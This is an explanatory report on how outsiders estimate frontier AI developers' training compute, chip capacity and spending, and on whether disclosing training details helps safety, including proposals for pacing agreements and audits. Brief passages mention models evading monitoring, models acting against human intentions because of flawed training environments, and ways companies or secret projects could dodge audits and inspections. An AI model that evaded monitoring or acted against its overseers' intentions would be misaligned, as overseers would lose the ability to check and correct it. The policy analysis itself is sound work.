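Some comparisons are still reliable, mainly because xAI has been fairly open. Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP is about 18 times the 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which has the largest high-precision estimate among the Chinese models. If both figures are accurate to within a factor of 3, the real ratio is very likely at least 4. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the largest known American run in mid-2025 was bigger than any known Chinese one, but not to rely on a precise ratio.

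Missing figures also make country totals less certain. Poleg's *Old/New* adds up the estimated training compute of each country's notable models, year by year, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The totals include only models with a numeric estimate. In the mid-2025 list, every model without one came from OpenAI or Google, so leaving them out understates the American share. Overestimates for other closed American models have the opposite effect, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is bigger.

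The change in the gap over time is even harder to measure. Suppose that estimates for American models drifted to three times too high over three years while Chinese developers kept publishing accurate figures. The American lead would seem to grow 44% a year even if compute was growing equally fast in both countries.

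## Measuring chips and spending in place of training runs, 2025 and 2026

A developer can hide the size of a training run much more easily than the chips and money behind it. Listed chip makers must report their revenue, companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and satellites can photograph large data centres. In 2026 Epoch AI released three datasets based on such evidence, covering who sells AI chips, who owns them and who uses them.

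These datasets measure computing capacity, meaning the combined peak speed of a company's chips, rather than the training compute of any one model. To add up different types of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents based on their peak speed in 8-bit operations. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so each Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

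### Chip sales and data centres

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install after the maker books the sale. A three-month delay would put the number running at about 16 million, and a six-month delay at about 12 million.

The computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023 (Epoch AI, 2026). Chip sales also show sudden changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter.

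Estimates for individual data centres allow comparisons between countries without training figures from developers such as OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't show how far China is behind overall.

### How much each developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta own huge numbers but use many for advertising and recommendations or, in Google's case, rent them to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), first published in September, describes a method for estimating the computing capacity available to five leading developers. The method counts chips a developer rents and excludes those its parent company rents to others.

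OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts the last figure slightly, to 1.95 gigawatts. The number of H100-equivalents this power can run depends on the chips used. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the other equipment. A GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s.

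All H100s: 1,950 megawatts ÷ 1,453 watts ≈ 1.34 million

All GB200s: 1,950 megawatts ÷ 2,090 watts × 2.53 ≈ 2.36 million

Epoch AI's estimate based on power is 1.74 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Its separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, is 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives about 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

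| Developer | Main evidence | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A power estimate in an OpenAI memo | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
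| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's statements about its data centres | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes Anthropic as almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI as probably fifth.

The estimate for DeepMind shows where the guesswork comes in. Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100-equivalents owned by Google, assumes that 69% were running, and gives DeepMind 46% of those:

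4.98 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.58 million

Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind's share could therefore be from a third to two-thirds.

The figure for Anthropic has a different weakness. It depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference between those ratios. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic has about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total above 1 million at least plausible.

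It is also somewhat unclear which chips to count. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Epoch AI excludes those chips because OpenAI does not pay for them. Anthropic does pay for the chips on which cloud companies run Claude for their customers, so Epoch AI includes them. This choice could change the totals by 10 to 25%.

These ranges are still much narrower than those for many training runs. The top of OpenAI's range is 1.75 times the bottom, compared with nine times for a training compute estimate labelled "Confident". OpenAI discloses little about individual models, but it is one of the developers whose total capacity outsiders know best.

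### What the share-offering filings added

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made public its plan to sell shares. On 2 November, the company added third-quarter accounts. These interim accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but they are still better evidence than anonymous reports.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, cites the amended filing for the company's compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI rounds the figure to nearly $10 billion. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news report, puts the expense at 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

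| Period | Compute and infrastructure spending | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | $433 million | Epoch AI |
| January to September 2025 | $4.381 billion | Amended filing |
| All of 2025 | $6.8 billion | Press reports (cloud compute) |
| First quarter of 2026 | Just under $3.4 billion | Nine-month total minus the other two quarters |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | October filing |
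| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion | Amended filing |

The 2023 figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, and probably also originated in the filing. US rules generally require three years of income statements in a first share offering, except from "emerging growth" companies, and Anthropic did not tick the box for that status on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

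You's growth rate is easy to check. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $39.5 billion a year, or 91 times the 2023 total. About 3.1 years separate the middle of 2023 from the middle of that quarter:

91^(1/3.1) ≈ 4.3

This is close to You's fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Earlier leaks can also be checked against the filings. If the press total for 2025 counts the same things as the filing, it implies spending of about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, between the average of $1.5 billion in the previous three quarters and the $3.4 billion in the following one. For the second quarter of 2026, the press had reported planned spending of around $6 billion, and the actual figure was $5.6 billion.

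Spending is a less direct measure of capacity than power, because compute prices vary widely. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of its third-quarter total on short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A 2026 deal suggests how large the difference could be. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long-term contracts in 2025.

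Anthropic's third-quarter spending would have paid for about 3 million H100-equivalents at $1.50 an hour, but only 1 million at $4.50. Capacity could also grow faster than spending as Anthropic leases its own data centres, which the company expects to replace short-term compute at a lower cost, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The filing also gives some idea of future spending, which figures for finished training runs cannot. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, about 1.8 times the annual rate of spending in the third quarter.

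When SpaceX filed for its own share offering in May 2026, it stated that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1 gigawatt, which is one reason the range for SpaceXAI is narrow. SpaceX's spending figures are less helpful because they combine the AI developer with the social network X. For OpenAI, outsiders still rely on press reports and occasional statements, such as its president's testimony that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

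### Why capacity does not reveal a model's training compute

With its estimated capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic could have performed 10^26 FLOP in a few days, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (1.19 million × 990 trillion per second × 40%) ≈ 212,000 seconds ≈ 2.5 days

In a year, the same chips could have completed about 150 runs of that size. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less compute than one such run. Nearly all of its capacity must therefore have gone to other uses, mainly serving users and running research experiments.

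OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, roughly half of its compute bill. Most of the rest went to serving users. Research took a larger share in 2024, but Epoch AI found that most of that year's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Knowing the research share therefore isn't enough to estimate the compute used in a final training run. Suppose OpenAI used 900,000 H100-equivalents for research, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. Over 90 days, again with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A final run that took 5% of this would use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, while one that took 40% would use 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much.

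Spending labeled "training" in a company's accounts can include more than training runs. Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users in 2025. It takes the training figure to cover all research and development compute, including experiments.

Some large runs also never lead to a released model. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but used 32,000 to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. An outsider who assumed Meta had used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips threefold.

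In 2026 Anthropic began publishing measurements of how it allocates compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these measurements as one of three ways for the public to follow AI development, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Readers can combine the allocation shares with the accounts to get rough dollar amounts. For example, ten percentage points of third-quarter spending would be about $1 billion. To estimate one model's training compute, outsiders would also need to know how much went to its final run.

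### What these measures are good for

Capacity and spending are better than per-model figures for comparing companies' overall resources. A developer can spend heavily on research without releasing a large model, and a list of training runs would miss that spending. Total research compute also matters for judging how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

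In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and research compute to the power of 0.45, so quadrupling compute alone would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. The argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with AI's help to its researchers. Figures for Anthropic's actual compute allocation could test this assumption.

World totals also help estimate how long the largest developers can keep growing faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's total tripled, they would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

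A company's chip capacity mostly provides an upper limit on the compute used to train an individual model, and this limit is more useful for some companies than for others. xAI had about 203,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and relatively few users to serve. Those chips could have performed about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, not far above the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3. The same calculation for OpenAI a year later gives 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is too high to show whether any particular model passed a legal threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

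Measures of chips and spending also cannot show whether a new model is better because of a larger training run or better methods. Growth in computing capacity may not match growth in training compute. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, similar to the trend in the largest training runs, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. If a developer's capacity quadruples while the share used for research falls from 70% to 50%, its research compute grows 2.9-fold, and the compute for its final training runs could grow by more or less than that.

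## Whether withholding training details helps or harms safety

Outsiders can use chip counts and company accounts to estimate only some of the figures that developers withhold. Developers cite safety as one reason for withholding training details, while critics argue that the secrecy makes AI less safe. Each side is partly right, because the effect on safety depends on which details are withheld. Keeping a new training method secret may slow a careless rival, but developers have much less reason to hide the total compute used for a model already on sale.

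### Early arguments about openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the debate in a 2017 paper, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development". He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term, but was more worried about the period when developers came close to building very advanced AI. If they all had the same science and source code, they would be nearly level, and any developer that paused for safety work might lose the race.

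Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good in both the short and long term. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, the closest of his categories to disclosing total training compute.

GPT-2 was the first well-known test of these ideas. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

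OpenAI tried to keep GPT-2 away from people who might misuse it, but still published the model's parameter count, which would not help a spammer. With GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld such figures too, citing competition and safety. Withholding them requires a different safety argument, that they would help other developers build powerful models.

### The case for withholding

A better training method helps every developer who reads about it, including those who test their models carelessly and governments that want to use AI for cyberattacks. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, for example, helped developers that had been training models too large for their compute budgets. Publishing a method also can't be undone, whereas a company can shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous.

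Publishing training details also narrows the leader's advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices spread through the industry faster when the leading company adopts them. On this view, Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to protect its lead. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that a company racing for the lead encourages others to race too, and that by Amodei's account a company in second place can still set a good example.

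Even disclosing only a compute total could make a race more dangerous. In an earlier paper, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, the danger grew as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

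Withholding training details can also drive a race. Anthropic says outsiders overestimated how much compute many of its 2026 models took. A competitor that made the same mistake might have rushed to build a bigger cluster than it needed.

### How much time secrecy bought

OpenAI's rivals took about a year to match GPT-4 without its training details. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, an exam-style test. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% in March 2024, 12 months after GPT-4's release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, scored 87.3% that July. If OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 around September 2022, these results came about 18 and 22 months after that.

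Rivals had been no faster to match GPT-3, although OpenAI published its size, token count and compute in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020 but kept it for its own researchers. AI21 Labs began offering customers a model of about GPT-3's size in August 2021, 15 months after OpenAI published those details.

The time competitors took to match GPT-4 is an imperfect measure of how much OpenAI's secrecy slowed them. Companies spent far more on AI after ChatGPT, which should have helped them catch up sooner, so the secrecy may still have delayed them by some months. It was also incomplete, since details of GPT-4 leaked in July 2023 and anyone could pay to use the model and study its answers.

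DeepSeek's experience shows more clearly that secrecy about training methods mattered more than secrecy about compute totals. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, also scored above GPT-4 on MMLU, but used only about 15% of GPT-4's leaked compute total. Knowing that total would not have told DeepSeek how to train with so little compute, and might even have suggested that matching GPT-4 was out of reach.

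The reasoning model o1 is better evidence for withholding. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 without explaining the training method in detail. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics, only four months later, but DeepSeek also published its method, which every other developer could then follow.

Secrecy about methods therefore seems to delay their spread by months rather than years, and the delay ends when one capable rival publishes them. Even a few months may be useful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

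### What outsiders would do with the figures

Forecasters and regulators need compute figures to project how many models will pass a legal threshold and to decide where to set it. If their estimates are three times too high, they may set the threshold too high to cover the models they were worried about.

Outsiders also need internal data to check what companies say about safety. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which the evaluator METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

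Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR saw the private data, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it differs from the company in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

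A third use is noticing a sudden acceleration in AI progress. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and reviewed internal data that included training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

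The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing the evidence would let outsiders confirm an acceleration, but it could also help rivals speed up.

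Outsiders can sometimes detect acceleration without any training figures. Epoch AI found the April 2024 speed-up using only test scores, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. But test scores don't show whether the cause was more compute or better methods. Estimates based on them can also be imprecise. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

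### Is compute too poor a measure of danger?

Some people doubt that publishing compute would help, because compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI gives several reasons for this view. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little compute. On a mathematics competition, the score of an early version of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by connecting it to a web browser or coding tools, which adds nothing to its training compute.

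Total training compute may become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for training models to reason had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If a unit of compute adds more ability in one stage than in the other, two models trained with the same total compute could differ greatly in ability.

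There is a good case against treating a compute total as a danger score, but that is a weak reason to withhold the total, because regulators can still learn from it. Suppose a new model matches last year's best model on every test. If the developer discloses that training took a fifth of the compute, regulators learn that training methods have improved and that their compute threshold may need to come down. They could not learn this from the test scores alone.

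Epoch AI points out that compute also has practical advantages. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are broadly comparable across companies. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so planned compute is one of the few warnings available before a large run.

Loss reflects some progress that compute doesn't, because better methods also improve it. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus called loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. Having both figures would be better still, because outsiders need both to measure efficiency.

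### How much each kind of information gives away

The table ranks training information from least to most useful to a rival. The order is a judgement.

| Information | What outsiders could do with it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute of a released model | Track growth, set thresholds, measure efficiency | Estimate the budget and roughly the model's size |
| Loss on the company's own test data | Follow the company's progress | See how fast the company is improving |
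| Compute for each stage of training | See how much goes to reinforcement learning | See which methods the company is investing in |
| Active parameters and tokens | Check the compute total | Work out running costs and copy the balance of size and data |
| Data recipe | Look for bias and copyright problems | Copy it |
| Algorithms and scaling laws | Understand why models improve | Copy them |

A compute total does help competitors a little. Suppose a company discloses that a model took 10^26 FLOP, and rivals guess that it used between 20 and 120 training tokens per parameter. With *r* for that ratio, the parameter formula gives:

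active parameters = √(10^26 ÷ (6 × r))

That compute total implies about 910 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and about 370 billion at 120, so it narrows the model's size to a roughly 2.5-fold range. Google's worry that rivals could combine a total with other details therefore has some basis. But rivals can already roughly guess a model's size from its price and speed, and knowing the size doesn't tell them how to train it.

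A surprisingly low compute total also reveals that a more efficient method exists. When Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, competitors learned that there was such a method to look for. Anthropic evidently thought this was safe to reveal, although it had redacted much of METR's evidence a month earlier.

A developer can consistently publish training compute totals while withholding its algorithms. The totals support most of the public uses described above, and they help rivals far less than the algorithms would. The case for publishing is weaker for planned runs, which a company could report to a regulator in confidence.

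### OpenAI's common limits

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, or "pace", its development of more capable models. An agreement to do this needs a measure of progress and a way to check it, so the argument about disclosure became more practical.

Pachocki, who had just published OpenAI's loss curve, proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to exceed a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be developing a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing.

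He expected models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI's released models would reach that range in five to six months. OpenAI's best internal model is already closer, at 0.732.

Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. The companies also use different test data. If a minimum loss of 0.70 applied to each company's own figures, even Claude 1 from 2023, with a loss of 0.313, would have broken the limit.

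Evaluators could fix this problem by giving every company the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily put together a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, describe a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing one. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, which are among a company's most closely guarded secrets.

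Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in large training runs. If someone leaked or stole those methods, or if a company broke the agreement, progress could suddenly jump. They still support the proposal as a start but prefer others.

### Anthropic's several measures

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposal but objected to using loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). He argued that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also argued that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model.

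Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss alone could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

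Besides loss, he wants to track a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI carries out and how well people oversee its AI agents, alongside its figures on compute allocation.

Outside evaluators would check these measures. Amodei proposes that each leading developer give a team of them the same kind of ongoing access employees have, and he compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September, and evaluators had begun work by November.

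Sharing training details confidentially with evaluators is the most direct answer to the conflict between secrecy and safety, because evaluators could see figures that would be too useful to rivals to publish. However, the public has to trust the evaluators. For METR's assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This helps protect against misleading omissions, but other researchers still can't repeat the analysis.

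### Audited reports of compute allocation

The AI Futures Project's preferred proposal concerns how a company divides its compute rather than how much it uses for any one model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips and classify it by whether it helps make models more capable. An independent auditor would check the result before the company published it.

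Larsen and Dean give an invented example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on research to improve capabilities, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. Companies would then agree to cap the share spent on improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to reach a more lasting agreement.

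The fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), describes reports issued every two weeks. Each would include the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. At first, a company could include the reports in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. Later, the reports could go into financial disclosures, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

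Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company could rent chips and leave them out of the log, or label capabilities research as safety work. They don't consider the basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra checks.

The published shares would give rivals little help with training a model and wouldn't reveal any model's training compute. But the logs would record the chip type and hours for each job, so an auditor could use them to calculate the total compute for a training run. If companies adopted this system, they could publish audited totals at little extra cost.

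### Do efficient models undermine agreements based on compute?

Some proposed agreements rely on inspectors to find every large computing cluster. The opening comment in backslashN's LessWrong thread argues that Anthropic's December statement is very bad news for such agreements, including Plan A, because clusters too small to monitor could soon be enough to build dangerous models.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs fairly little hardware. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, one H100 would take about 8,000 years, so 8,000 H100s could finish in a year. That is about 0.04% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a secret project starting one year later could match the model with about 2,700 chips, and one starting two years later could do so with about 900.

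Vladimir Nesov replied that the most worrying abilities may need more compute than that. He guesses that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the newest methods. He expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take about 1.5 × 10^27, which would need 15 times as many chips as a 10^26 run of the same length. Inspectors could find a cluster of that size much more easily.

His reply shows that compute-based agreements can still work for the largest runs, but it doesn't solve the problem of falling compute requirements. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew a more modest conclusion than backslashN: secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters each year, but they would then have to inspect more ordinary businesses and universities.

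Anthropic's statement is useful both to inspectors and to anyone planning a secret project, but inspectors probably gain more from it. This is because people running a secret project can find out how much compute they need during training, while inspectors have to decide in advance which clusters to watch.
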